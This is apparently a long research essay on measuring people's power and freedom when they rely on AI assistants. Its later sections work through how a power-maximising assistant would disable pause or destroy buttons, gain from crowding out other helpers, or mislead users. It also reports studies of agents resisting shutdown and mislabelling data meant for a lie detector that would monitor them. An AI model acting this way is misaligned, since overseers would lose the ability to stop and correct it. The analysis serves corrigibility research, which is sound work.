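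The parallel with the prisoner is weaker than it looks, because learning to like prison leaves the prisoner's range of outcomes unchanged, while winning a ruler's favour lets a courtier do things that were impossible before. People often gain abilities by changing themselves, for example by getting over a fear of flying, so the adaptation itself can't be what is wrong in the master's case. The wrong seems to lie in the indignity of having to change oneself to please the master, and in the master's continuing ability to take everything back.

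Pettit also objects to this second feature directly, saying that the "fragility" of such a position is too great for it to count as freedom. But fragility depends on how likely something is to break, and in the case of the generous ruler Pettit says that the likelihood doesn't settle the matter, so these are separate concerns. Suppose a volunteer is available 99% of the time and a paid servant 90% of the time, and each can write the six languages the person doesn't know. If reliability counts as it does in goal-attainment power, the person has 2.98 bits with the volunteer and 2.78 with the servant. But the servant does better on Pettit's test, if the servant is bound to come when called and misses days only through illness.

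Even when a measure accounts for the probability of loss, there may still be something to worry about, because people who know that somebody can cut them off may behave differently even if it never happens. The best evidence in Pettit's paper is a variation in which the subjects can keep the gifts coming by fawning on the ruler and the ruler's favourites. A measure with a wide enough list of goals would capture part of this effect. For example, a subject might be able to criticise the ruler or use the hospital, but not both. If the ruler didn't care about criticism, both would be possible and the score would show no loss. Pettit would still call the subjects unfree, but the disagreement would then be about their standing rather than what they can bring about.

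Pettit grants that dependence on favour comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. Where to set the limit is therefore "a matter of judgement or stipulation".

### Sen's reply

*The Idea of Justice* answers Pettit by comparing three situations of a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help:

- Unhelped: nobody helps her, so she stays at home.
- Helped: a local social security system provides helpers, or volunteers come out of goodwill. They always help her, and she goes out whenever she wants.
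- Served: she has well-paid servants "who obey – and have to obey – her command", and she goes out whenever she wants.

Sen says that the woman lacks the capability to go out when no one helps her, and has much the same capability whether helpers or servants assist her. The republican view sees her as unfree both when no one helps her and when helpers assist her. Sen accepts that this view captures a real difference between helpers and servants, which the idea of capability misses. But he objects to classing her situation with helpers alongside her situation without help, as though social provision made no difference to a disabled person's freedom. He concludes that capability and independence are two of several aspects of freedom, and that neither can replace the other.

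In the first version of Sen's comparison, from his 2001 reply to Pettit, which Qizilbash quotes, only volunteers help the woman. The 2009 version adds the social security system, which makes the criticism less convincing. A legal claim to help isn't a favour, because officials have to honour it and citizens can punish a government that abolishes it. Pettit's treatment of the police suggests that such a system would pass the second test. The volunteers clearly fail it, but Pettit allows that favours can make a difference, and describes the generous ruler's subjects as much better off than before. Sen's comparison does establish that a woman whose neighbours take her out every day can do things she couldn't do without them, and any measure of power should reflect that.

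Begon agrees with Pettit about what policy should aim for, because people can't plan a life around help that may stop, and they shouldn't have to court the goodwill of those who give it. In a footnote, Begon suggests replacing the servants with machines to avoid ethical concerns about employing them. Begon also asks for more than Pettit does. Suppose one ruler sets up hospitals and schools and then hands them over to an independent body, while another keeps control of them. Pettit's test counts only the first ruler's subjects as free. Begon thinks even these subjects lack an important kind of freedom, because they had no say in which services the ruler created. No individual can have the final say over a service that affects a whole group, so Begon proposes that the group decide democratically.

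Qizilbash shows that Sen's approach can distinguish a woman helped by volunteers from one who has servants, without adopting Pettit's theory. Suppose the woman can keep her self-respect only if she doesn't depend on volunteers. With servants, she can then both go out and keep her self-respect, which she also values, but with volunteers she can achieve only one of the two. A designer uses the same method when they list writing the letter oneself as a separate goal.

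### When the helper knows more than the person giving orders

Sen's servants take the woman where she wants to go, and she can see whether they have. But many people give orders whose results they can't check. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole analysed this in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

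In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project from several that look alike, and some of the projects would be disastrous. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A boss who is informed picks their own favourite. A boss who isn't informed does best to approve whatever an informed subordinate proposes, provided their interests are similar enough. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability

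(1 − E) × e

even though the boss has the right to overrule it every time.

Someone who orders a Turkish letter but doesn't read Turkish is in the boss's position, because they choose the language but the assistant chooses the words. Suppose they can judge the wording of one letter in ten, perhaps because a Turkish friend is visiting, and the assistant can always judge it. The assistant then decides the wording 90% of the time. If the wording it prefers suits the person 80% of the time, they get suitable wording 10% + (90% × 0.8) = 82% of the time.

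Most of that 82% depends on agreement between the assistant and the person, so the reason for the agreement matters. The assistant may have learned how this person likes to write, and would write differently for someone with other tastes. It is then like the doctor who follows the patient's known wishes, and both Sen and Pettit would count the result towards the person's freedom. Or the assistant may have a single house style that this person happens to like, which is luck in Barry's sense. One person's letters can't show which is true, so somebody would have to see what the assistant writes for people who want something else.

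### Four helpers compared

Suppose the person who knows two languages can get letters in the other six from one of four helpers: a translation program they own and run on their own computer, a translator they pay, a neighbour who volunteers, or an assistant that a company runs on its servers. Total power is 3 bits with any helper that does as the person asks, and each helper mediates 2 bits if the person has no substitute. The tests show differences between the helpers that don't appear in these figures.

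| Helper | Does the person's preference win, whatever it is? | Who can end the help at will? | Who settles details that the person can't check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program the person owns | Yes, within what the program can do | Nobody, though the program can break | The program, with the habits its maker built in |
| Paid translator | Yes, within the terms of the job | The translator, after any notice period | The translator |
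| Volunteer | Only for letters the neighbour is willing to write | The neighbour, at any moment | The neighbour |
| Company's assistant | Only for requests the company allows | The company, within its contract and the law | The assistant, as the company has trained it |

An employer can rely less securely on a paid translator than on Sen's servants, who have to obey, because real employees can resign. Having money and being able to hire someone else protects the employer from depending much on any one translator's goodwill. But an employer who loses their income also loses the use of six languages, even though nobody has withdrawn a favour. An ability can therefore pass Pettit's second test and still be easy to lose.

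The company can also change its assistant without withdrawing it. After an update, the assistant might refuse to write complaints or might write more blandly, and a person who doesn't read Turkish might never notice the blander writing. A contract with a long notice period or a rival assistant of similar quality and price would reduce this risk. Neither would fully protect the person against third parties such as the US government, which made Anthropic withdraw two models in 2026.

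These results depend on the arrangement more than on the technology. The person would need a company's continuing permission to use a language model on the company's servers, but not to run the same model on their own computer. If the company handed the service over to an independent body with fixed rules, the arrangement might satisfy Pettit. By Begon's standard, the users would also need a say in those rules.

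### The helper as part of the person

All these comparisons assume a boundary between a person and their helper. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned that boundary in *The Extended Mind* (1998), and their argument is the strongest case for counting an outside resource fully as a person's own. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook that he always carries. To get to an exhibition, Otto looks up the museum's address in his notebook, while Inga recalls it from memory. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if we say that Inga believed the museum was at that address before she recalled it, we should say that Otto believed it before he looked it up.

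They list four features of the notebook that make this plausible:

1. It is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at its contents easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. The information is there because he consciously accepted it at some time in the past.

Clark and Chalmers are less sure that the fourth feature is necessary. They also allow that another person, such as a secretary, could serve the same function as the notebook.

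If Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, measuring his power without it would be as odd as measuring Inga's without part of her brain. By the same reasoning, if an AI assistant had become part of someone's mind, that person's having little power without it needn't count against the assistant.

An assistant on a phone could have the first three features for someone who uses it all day. The fourth is a problem for the Turkish letters, because the person never knew Turkish and never accepted the words in them. An assistant that looks things up in the person's own notes is a much better candidate. The conditions also concern beliefs, so applying them to a skill such as writing Turkish would need a further argument. Critics such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object more generally that a resource can be tightly connected to a mind without being part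 of it.

Automatic acceptance, the third feature, can also give someone else influence over a person. Otto avoids this because he wrote the notebook himself. But when an assistant composes the answer, a person who accepts it automatically is like the uninformed boss who approves whatever the subordinate proposes. The assistant has more real authority the more automatically the person accepts its answers.

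Counting the assistant as part of the person wouldn't remove the dependence on favour either. If a company can rewrite Otto's notebook and the notebook is part of his mind, the company can rewrite part of his mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. That is a reason to give Otto secure control of the notebook, but it doesn't justify a measure that ignores who else controls it.

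### Putting the tests into a formula

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reviews three ways economists have tried to measure the freedom that a set of options gives a person. The first counts the options. The second values the set by its best option, according to the person's preferences. The third compares sets under all the preferences the person might turn out to have, and ranks one set at least as high as another only if its best option is at least as good under every one of those preferences. The second approach fails the content test for the reason Sen gave. The third passes it for the preferences it includes, and goal-attainment power resembles this approach because it covers many possible goals.

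These measures leave out how the choice came about. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Her society may have ruled out engineering for women, a local chieftain may have pressed her into teaching, or an official may have made the choice for her. She has the same job in each case, and it might even be the one she would have chosen freely.

To count only results that the person's preference brings about, the designer of a formula can subtract the chance that each goal would come true anyway, as Barry's arithmetic suggests. Adding up many possible goals addresses content, as long as the list includes things an assistant might refuse to do. A detailed list also addresses much of the problem of real authority. If the goals specify the tone of a Turkish letter as well as its language, an assistant that writes in only one style serves only the goals that fit that style,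 and the score falls.

Begon's condition on how people form their preferences is harder to include. Goal-attainment power covers all the listed goals, whichever one the person currently has. An assistant that persuaded somebody to prefer Turkish would therefore neither gain nor lose from the change of preference itself, so the measure removes one motive for manipulation but doesn't penalise manipulation.

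When a person depends on another party's favour, the designer needs to account separately for the probability that the help will stop and the other party's power to stop it. The probability can go into the forecast of what the helper will do. To capture the power, the designer could calculate the person's score as if everyone who is allowed to withdraw the help does so. The person would then have 3 bits with the program they own and 1 bit with the volunteer. With a company that must give 30 days' notice, they would have 3 bits for the first month and 1 bit after that. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model applies such pessimism only to the person's plans, whereas here it would enter the score itself.

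Whatever the formula, the designer would still have to decide which hostile acts to consider, since a burglar could always take the computer. Pettit said no theory could avoid this judgement. One reasonable rule is to include only what another party may do at its own discretion, without breaking a law or a contract.

None of these tests gives the polyglot a higher score just for using their own skill. If the translation program were perfectly reliable and its owner could specify everything that mattered about a letter, the owner and the polyglot would tie at 3 bits on every calculation above. Their scores would differ only for a goal such as writing the letter oneself. If the volunteer or the company's assistant replaced the program, the scores would also differ once the measure accounted for who could withdraw the help.

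## Why the objective rewards a capable assistant that stays switched on

An assistant that maximises total power gets full credit for whatever the person can obtain by giving it an order. Its own capability and survival therefore affect its score, even though the objective measures only the person's power.

### From the person's options to the assistant's resources

The person who knows two languages has 3 bits of total power while the assistant can write in eight. Suppose the assistant has some spare time before the next letter. It could learn eight more languages and tell the person about them, which would let the person choose among 16 letters (4 bits). It could get access to the person's email account. The person could then have any of the original eight letters sent or saved as a draft, which also gives 16 outcomes. Or it could rent enough computing power to write to two people at once.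 The person could then choose a language for each recipient, giving 8 × 8 = 64 outcomes, or 6 bits. These gains last only while the assistant is running, so each improvement gives it more reason to stay on.

Heitzig and Potham score a person's power over the long term, and further steps of this kind keep raising that score however much power the person already has. In the simplest version of their formula, a permanent extra bit raises the score by one bit whether the person starts from 3 bits or from 30.

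This argument resembles instrumental convergence, a well-known argument that AI systems with very different goals would find the same means useful, among them money, computing power and staying switched on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". An assistant that maximises total power also protects itself as a means, but it gains only from capabilities that the person can direct, whereas a system with ends of its own gains from any capability it can use. Access to an email account, for example, adds nothing if the assistant won't send what the person asks it to. Salge and Polani's robot empowerment, by contrast, rises with what the robot can do, whether or not anybody can direct it.

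The objective therefore gives the assistant a reason to obey and to make its abilities known, but it doesn't specify where the resources come from. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes the power to do things from power over other people. A researcher who develops a cure for cancer gains power to do things, and so do the patients. But money, land and equipment are often limited, so one party's gain can leave others with less. An assistant that counted only one person's power would ignore those losses.

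Heitzig and Potham's objective counts everyone's power and gives extra weight to people who have little. At the basic setting of that weight, no gain to one other person who starts with 1 bit of power can make up for taking someone from 1 bit to 0, but gains to two such people can make up for it if each ends up with more than 2 bits.

### Capability that only the assistant can use

Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant might become powerful as a side effect, which they call "inadvertent power seeking". For example, it might do research and report everything it finds. If it can understand some findings that the person can't, it may gain more power from the research than the person does.

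Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version of the theory has a more precise example, in which a robot faces a row of closed boxes full of switches. Each switch controls one aspect of the world. In every box, a person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches, and only the robot can read the rest. The robot can open boxes, hand over switches and flip the ones it keeps, but it can't talk. It opens a box, hands over the readable switches and moves on to the next. It keeps the others because handing them over would take time and give the person nothing they could use. If each box holds ten switches and four are readable, then after five boxes the person controls 20 switches and the robot controls 30, which is 20 bits and 30 bits if each switch has two settings.

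The robot leaves its own switches alone because it doesn't know how the person would want them set and flipping them takes time. But if the example is changed slightly, so that each new box opens only after the robot has flipped every switch it kept from the previous box, the robot flips them all.

In another variation, some switches would destroy the world, and they become more common with each box. The robot doesn't always choose the best action, so it might flip one by mistake. At some point the expected loss outweighs what the person would gain from the next box, and the robot does best to stop opening boxes.

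The robot's extra power from the switches it keeps is a by-product that the objective neither rewards nor penalises. If the robot could take orders such as "flip switch 7", each switch would add to the person's power, and the objective would reward the robot for keeping it.

Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether such power-seeking is a problem when human power rises with it. Two philosophical papers lend this some support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses theorems by Turner and colleagues, who count a system as more powerful when it is better placed to achieve its goals. It argues that seeking power in this sense is unsurprising and doesn't show that a system would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Bales argues that one party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing any.

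However, the suggestion that the by-product is harmless assumes that the assistant stays obedient. The person's score is based on a forecast in which the assistant keeps to its policy. Suppose that after the fifth box an attacker takes over the robot and uses its switches against the person. The person would then face 30 bits of hostile control, even though their score had risen with every box. Bales, following Pettit, also allows that a system can dominate people by having an illegitimate ability to control them, even if it never uses that ability. Bales's case for worrying about this assumes AI systems with no concern for human flourishing. An obedient assistant isn't such a system, but it could become one if it stopped obeying. The rise in human power along the way is a real benefit, but it doesn't limit how much people could lose afterwards.

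### A pause button and a destroy button

In Proposition 10, Heitzig and Potham examine whether an assistant with their objective would let a person stop it. The person has x bits of power unaided and y bits with the assistant's help, so the mediated power is y − x. The person can press a pause button, which stops and restarts the assistant, or a destroy button, which ends it permanently. The assistant can disable either button.

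A working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because they can combine each of their other goals with having the assistant paused or running. A working destroy button adds another bit. The assistant expects the person to have it paused in any given step with probability p and to destroy it with probability q. It also discounts the person's future power by a factor g for each step of delay.

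If the assistant disables both buttons, the person has y bits in every step. If it leaves only the pause button enabled, the person has y + 1 bits while the assistant runs and x + 1 bits while it is paused. The button thus adds 1 bit all the time and costs y − x bits during pauses. The assistant starts out running, so pauses can begin only in the next step, and their share of the discounted future is p × g. When x and y are both large, Heitzig and Potham find that the assistant prefers to leave the pause button enabled roughly when

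p × g × (y − x) < 1

They also ran a numerical simulation with y = 100, x = 90 and g = 0.99, varying the probabilities p and q. Unless q was negligible, the assistant left the pause button enabled but disabled the destroy button as long as p was below about 1/11. The simple rule gives a threshold of about 1/10 for the same numbers.

The assistant usually has less reason to leave a destroy button enabled than a pause button, because destruction is permanent. In the 2025 paper's example, the person can attain 100 goals with help and pauses the assistant with a probability of 1% per step. If the chance of destruction is also 1% per step, the assistant never leaves the destroy button enabled. If the chance is 0.1%, the assistant leaves it enabled only when the person could attain at least about 92 of the 100 goals without help.

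Under this rule, people keep a pause button only if they seldom use it. Someone who relies on the assistant for 10 bits and would pause it half the time loses the button, despite wanting it most. The model treats p as fixed, but an assistant that could influence p would gain by lowering it, either by working so well that the person has no reason to pause it or by talking them out of pausing.

### The pause condition in bits

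The proof of Proposition 10 assigns the value −y^α to a step in which the person has y bits of power, where α is a negative number that reflects how strongly the objective protects people from having little power. The paper's definitions appear to give −2^(αy) instead, and the difference affects the size of the result. A change of units probably explains it. In the 2025 version of this example, y was a number of goals, and −y^α was the correct value. The later version measures power in bits, and y bits correspond to 2^y goals.

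The condition is easy to recalculate from the definitions. With α = −1, a step is worth −1/2 if the person has 1 bit, −1/4 if they have 2, −1/8 if they have 3, and so on. In the running example, the person has 1 bit unaided and 3 bits with the assistant:

- With the pause button disabled, the person has 3 bits in every step, worth −1/8.
- With the button enabled and the assistant running, they have 4 bits, worth −1/16.
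- With the button enabled and the assistant paused, they have 2 bits, worth −1/4.

Pauses have a weight of p × g, so enabling the button is better when (1 − p × g)/16 + (p × g)/4 is less than 1/8. This simplifies to p × g < 1/3. For any x and y, the condition is

p × g × (2^(y − x) − 1) < 1

Mediated power now appears as an exponent. The same method gives a limit for the destroy button. In every row of the table, g is 0.99, the person rarely pauses the assistant, and total power apart from the buttons is 3 bits.

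| The person, without the assistant | Unaided power | Mediated power | Pause button stays enabled if p × g is below | Destroy button stays enabled if q is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten one language and can write in one | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1/7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Can write in two languages | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1/3 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Has learned two more and can write in four | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 1 in 600 |
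| Can write in all eight languages | 3 bits | 0 bits | No limit | 1 in 200 |

Since p × g is always below 1, the assistant never disables the pause button for someone who can write in four languages. If a person with two languages pauses the assistant one step in five, p × g is about 0.2, which is below the limit of 1/3, so the assistant leaves the button enabled. If the person then forgets a language, the limit falls to 1/7 and the assistant disables the button. Total power hasn't changed, so the assistant's resistance to being switched off comes from mediated power. This resistance grows when people lose skills and shrinks when they are taught new ones. Once the assistant has disabled both buttons, unaided power no longer affects its score, because it expects never to be absent.

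The recalculation also changes how to read the simulation. If 100 and 90 are bits, the assistant mediates 10 bits and would leave the pause button enabled only if p were below about 1 in 1,000. If they are numbers of goals, as in the 2025 version, and the button adds one goal, the threshold of 1/11 is correct. But an assistant that raises the number of goals from 90 to 100 mediates only about 0.15 bits. The 1/11 threshold therefore doesn't describe an assistant on which somebody relies heavily in either case. Heitzig and Potham's general conclusion that the pause button stays enabled unless p, q or y − x is too large still holds, but y − x becomes too large at a much lower value than their approximation suggests.

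Making the objective more protective of people with little power lowers the limit further. With α = −2, the limit on p × g in the running example drops from 1/3 to 1/5, because the formula counts the person's 2 bits during a pause as a more serious loss. A designer who strengthens this protection to prevent disempowerment therefore gets an assistant that is less willing to be paused.

The last row of the table needs a different explanation, because the polyglot loses no languages when the assistant is gone. The assistant still disables the destroy button unless the chance of destruction is very small. It does this because the objective counts the person's choices about whether to pause or destroy the assistant as power, and destroying the assistant takes those choices away.

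*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a related problem. If a person wants a system to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal. A system that mistakenly treats those steps as rewarding in themselves can keep collecting reward by staying on and never completing the shutdown.

### Other reasons to accept being switched off

In Proposition 10, the assistant predicts how often the person will press the pause button but learns nothing from the press. The button is worth the same 1 bit whether the assistant is working well or badly. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot's uncertainty about what the person wants gives it a different reason to let itself be stopped. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

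Suppose a robot has drafted a letter and estimates a 60% chance that sending it would do good worth 1 and a 40% chance that it would do harm worth −1. Sending it at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who can tell a good letter from a bad one, the person stops the bad letters and the average rises to 0.6. The robot benefits from the off switch because the person knows whether the letter is good and the robot doesn't. An assistant built to ignore people's actual goals loses this benefit but also avoids the risk of guessing those goals wrongly.

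The benefit isn't guaranteed in the off-switch game either. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and finds that this can give the AI new reasons to disable the switch. For example, an assistant that knows a Turkish letter is good may do better to send it than to leave the decision to someone who can't read it.

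Another approach changes which power counts. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI systems whose only aim is to help a designated person understand, guide, correct and control them. Such a system preserves itself only so that the person can keep using it, and it shuts down immediately when told to. It acquires resources only as the person directs.

In one of their examples, a system doesn't speak the person's language. It learns the language in its spare time so that the person can correct it in words, tells them what it is doing, and offers to try to forget the language if this was a mistake. Another system notices that it is using more resources than it needs. It plans to cut its use to 80%, expects no significant loss from this, and asks the person whether that is the right level. It could go as low as 45%, but would then be slow and less intelligent.

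Potham co-wrote both proposals, but they differ on how the assistant responds to a pause. In Proposition 10, it weighs the pause against the help the person would lose. Under Potham and Harms's proposal, it accepts the pause without weighing that loss, even if the person loses 2 bits. This removes mediated power as a reason to resist. However, the paper sets out a research programme and doesn't report training such a system, so it remains to be shown that training can produce one.

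### Agents and people that keep a system running

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that common arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown rest on assumptions that need more defence. It adds that knowing where resistance comes from, and how far it goes, would help designers decide which safety measures are worth their drawbacks. Proposition 10 shows both for one idealised planner, whose resistance comes from y − x. Researchers can't inspect a formula like this for language-model agents, so they have to infer the agents' reasons from behaviour.

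*SurvAIval* (2026) reports tests of tool-using agents in which some gave their task as the reason for resisting and others gave their own fate. Lowering the stakes reduced the share of episodes in which agents resisted and cited their own fate from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited their task stayed at 12%. Giving agents less autonomy roughly halved the share in which they cited their task and left the other share unchanged.

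Some results are hard to explain by the task alone. Agents labelling transcripts to train a lie detector mislabelled deceptive ones in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. But when a cost cut threatened an ordinary tool, agents acted against the cut in 64% of episodes, compared with 51% when it threatened the agent itself. An assistant that maximised total power would similarly defend the person's dictionary as readily as itself if the person would lose as much power without it. *SurvAIval* cautions that an agent's stated reasons don't establish its motives, but the tests make it plausible that an agent can resist shutdown without placing any special value on its own survival.

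People can also keep a system running. Someone who would lose a lot by pressing the pause button may hesitate even when the assistant has left it enabled. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes organisations that keep the legal authority and physical access to stop an AI system but find it increasingly difficult to do so because they have no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, retained human expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. All three raise x in Proposition 10. They reduce how much the person who orders a pause loses by it, and they also raise the limit on p × g up to which the assistant leaves the button enabled.

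## How an assistant can crowd out other tools and helpers

A person loses little when an assistant disappears if another tool or helper can take over. The assistant becomes indispensable when no good alternative remains. Rewarding it for the person's total power can lead to this, because the assistant may have no reason to keep alternatives going or may gain from their disappearance.

### Letting an alternative lapse

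Take again the neighbour who will write letters in two languages the person doesn't know. The assistant's eight languages include these two.

| | Total power | Unaided power | Mediated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour is available | 8 letters, 3 bits | 4 letters, 2 bits | 1 bit |
| The neighbour has stopped | 8 letters, 3 bits | 2 letters, 1 bit | 2 bits |

When the neighbour stops, unaided power falls from 2 bits to 1 and total power stays at 3, so an assistant that maximises total power is indifferent to the loss. If the assistant answers in seconds and the neighbour takes a week, the person will usually ask the assistant, and the neighbour may get out of practice or find something else to do. The assistant could prevent this by passing some letters to the neighbour, but those letters would arrive later, which would slightly lower the assistant's score because goal-attainment power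 discounts delay.

The indifference is complete only if the assistant can do everything the neighbour can and never fails. If the neighbour also writes in a ninth language, the person has log2 9 = 3.17 bits with both helpers, and losing the neighbour reduces this by 0.17 bits.

A backup also has some value for the languages the assistant already covers, because Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to goals that a person can attain reliably. If the assistant fails to deliver one letter in ten, and the person still has time to ask the neighbour, total power is 2.86 bits with the neighbour and 2.78 without, a difference of 0.08 bits. If the assistant fails only once in a hundred letters, the difference shrinks to 0.007 bits. In both cases, losing the neighbour lowers unaided power by a full bit. The incentive to preserve a backup weakens as the assistant becomes more reliable, which is also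 when people are likely to use the backup least.

An objective that counts everyone's power gives the assistant another reason to keep the neighbour translating. If the neighbour earns a living from translating letters, losing that income reduces what the neighbour can do and lowers the assistant's score. But this doesn't protect the person's access to a second translator, because the score would not fall if the neighbour found equally good work elsewhere.

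### Gaining when an alternative disappears

The assistant has an active incentive to crowd out alternatives if they affect how often the person pauses it. Somebody with a capable neighbour can switch the assistant off for an evening without losing much, so they may do it more often. The earlier calculation for the pause button treated the frequency of pauses as fixed, but here that frequency depends on whether the neighbour is available.

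Each pause takes the person from 3 bits to 2 if the neighbour is there, and from 3 bits to 1 if not. If p is the share of time the assistant spends paused, the person's average power is

3 − p with the neighbour

3 − 2p without the neighbour

Suppose the person pauses the assistant 30% of the time while the neighbour is available, and 5% of the time once the neighbour stops helping. Average power then rises from 2.7 bits to 2.9, so the assistant does better without the neighbour. If pausing falls only to 20%, average power drops to 2.6 bits, and the assistant does better when the neighbour stays available.

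On this simple average, the assistant gains only if the person pauses it less than half as often as before. Heitzig and Potham's objective penalises low power more heavily, so with the setting used earlier for the pause button, pausing would have to fall to less than a third of its former level. Alternatives make pauses more likely but less damaging, and the assistant's incentive depends on which effect is larger.

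Replacing the assistant is different from pausing it. If the person switches to another assistant that writes in the same eight languages, they still have 3 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's power loses nothing when an equal takes over, and it should favour a better successor. It has a reason to resist only if it expects the replacement to give the person less power, by the assistant's own measure.

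People often have good reasons to switch this way. The alternative may be cheaper or more private, or the person may enjoy the neighbour's company. The active incentive is therefore most troubling when the person values something that the measure leaves out. The incentive can also arise by mistake, if the assistant underestimates what a rival can do.

An assistant could reduce pausing without harming the neighbour. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make those people's goals harder to attain. They are thinking of coordination problems, but an assistant that gained from fewer pauses could similarly exaggerate how busy the neighbour is.

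### Becoming hard to replace

The sociologist Richard Emerson described the general pattern in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), where "power" means power over somebody. His rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. This dependence increases with how much B wants what A can provide, and decreases with how easily B could get it elsewhere.

In the letter example, the person still wants the same letters after the neighbour stops helping, but now has only one source for six of the languages. Whoever controls the assistant therefore gains power over the person. Emerson's rule applies whether or not anybody seeks this power, so it covers an assistant that only lets the neighbour stop helping.

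Emerson also described how the weaker party can restore the balance. It can care less about what the stronger party provides, find other sources, join with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives, or give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship. A company with millions of customers depends very little on any one of them, so a single customer's best protection is usually another supplier.

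The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled a more deliberate route in *Management Entrenchment* (1989), in which managers choose investments that are worth more under them than under anyone else. Suppose a firm would be worth 100 under any competent manager if it followed a general plan. Under a specialised plan, it would be worth 97 with the present manager and 85 with the best successor. The specialised plan costs the owners 3, and firing the manager afterwards would cost them another 12. The manager can use the threat of that further loss to keep the job and demand higher pay.

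An assistant could do something similar by filing a person's letters under a private index that no other program can read. But unlike a manager, who wants to keep the job, an assistant that maximises total power benefits only through what the person can do. It would accept a worse filing system only if fewer pauses or fewer switches to weaker alternatives made up for the loss. An assistant whose training has given it a preference for its own survival would be more like the manager.

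Economists call the cost of moving from one supplier to another a switching cost. Paul Klemperer, in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987), distinguishes the cost of making the switch, the cost of learning to use the new product, and costs that firms create through contracts or loyalty schemes. These costs can make an equally good alternative much less useful in practice.

Suppose a rival assistant writes in the same eight languages, and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. If the person can switch to the rival at once, the current assistant mediates no power. If switching takes 30 steps, the person's unaided power is about 2.4 bits and the current assistant mediates about 0.6 bits. If it takes 100 steps, the current assistant mediates about 1.5 bits, even though the rival's abilities are the same.

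An assistant can raise switching costs by doing its job well. As it learns how a person likes to write, it writes better letters for them, and a new helper without this knowledge becomes a poorer substitute. The objective rewards this improvement because total power rises. If the assistant also kept its notes in a form that a rival could read, unaided power would be higher but total power would be about the same, so the objective gives little reward for doing this.

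### Assistants that favour products linked to themselves

Some language models rate rivals less favourably when told which model they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to evaluate job candidates, security software and a medical chatbot. Each candidate praised a particular AI model, and each product ran on one. The researchers told the models either their true identity or a false one.

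When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it gave security software built on GPT an average rating of 5.74 out of 7, compared with 5.62 for software built on Gemini. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. Across the three kinds of evaluation, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 tests, with GPT-4o doing so in all 12 of its tests and Gemini in 8 of 12. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the pattern.

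The differences were often less than a quarter of a point, and newer models have since replaced both. The preference followed a false name as well as a true one, so a company's wish to promote its own product can't be the whole explanation. An assistant that maximised a person's power would need to estimate what the person could do with a rival. Such a bias would make that estimate too low, and the assistant might discourage a switch that wouldn't harm the person.

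Programming assistants can also influence which services people use. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) describes models that favor particular service providers when writing code, and warns that they may replace the service in a user's program without permission. The user can reverse the change if they notice it. Otherwise, they may build more and more of the program around a provider they didn't choose.

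The choice can be even harder to see when an assistant acts on someone's behalf. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that searches either Expedia or Booking.com without showing the user which. The program may report the results accurately, but its choice of site limits what the user can consider. If this happens repeatedly, people may not know which other sites they could use without the assistant.

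Chatbots differ in how firmly they recommend products. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked several services 117 real shopping questions, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for the AI summaries in Google Search. The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question.

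These figures measure how the advice sounds, not whether it favours the chatbot's maker. In one of the paper's examples, Google's summary named an Oppo phone as the best for photographs, although Google sells its own phones. But if a company does decide to favour its own products, confident advice gives it more influence over its users.

### Platforms that shut out rival assistants

A company that controls a widely used service can remove alternatives directly. In October 2025, Meta changed the business terms of its messaging service WhatsApp to exclude other companies' general-purpose chatbots starting in January 2026, while keeping its own assistant in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

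Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an assistant that could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected that the assistant didn't identify itself as software. Perplexity replied that people should be free to choose who shops for them. Amazon raised security concerns, and it also had a commercial interest in the outcome because it offers its own shopping assistant.

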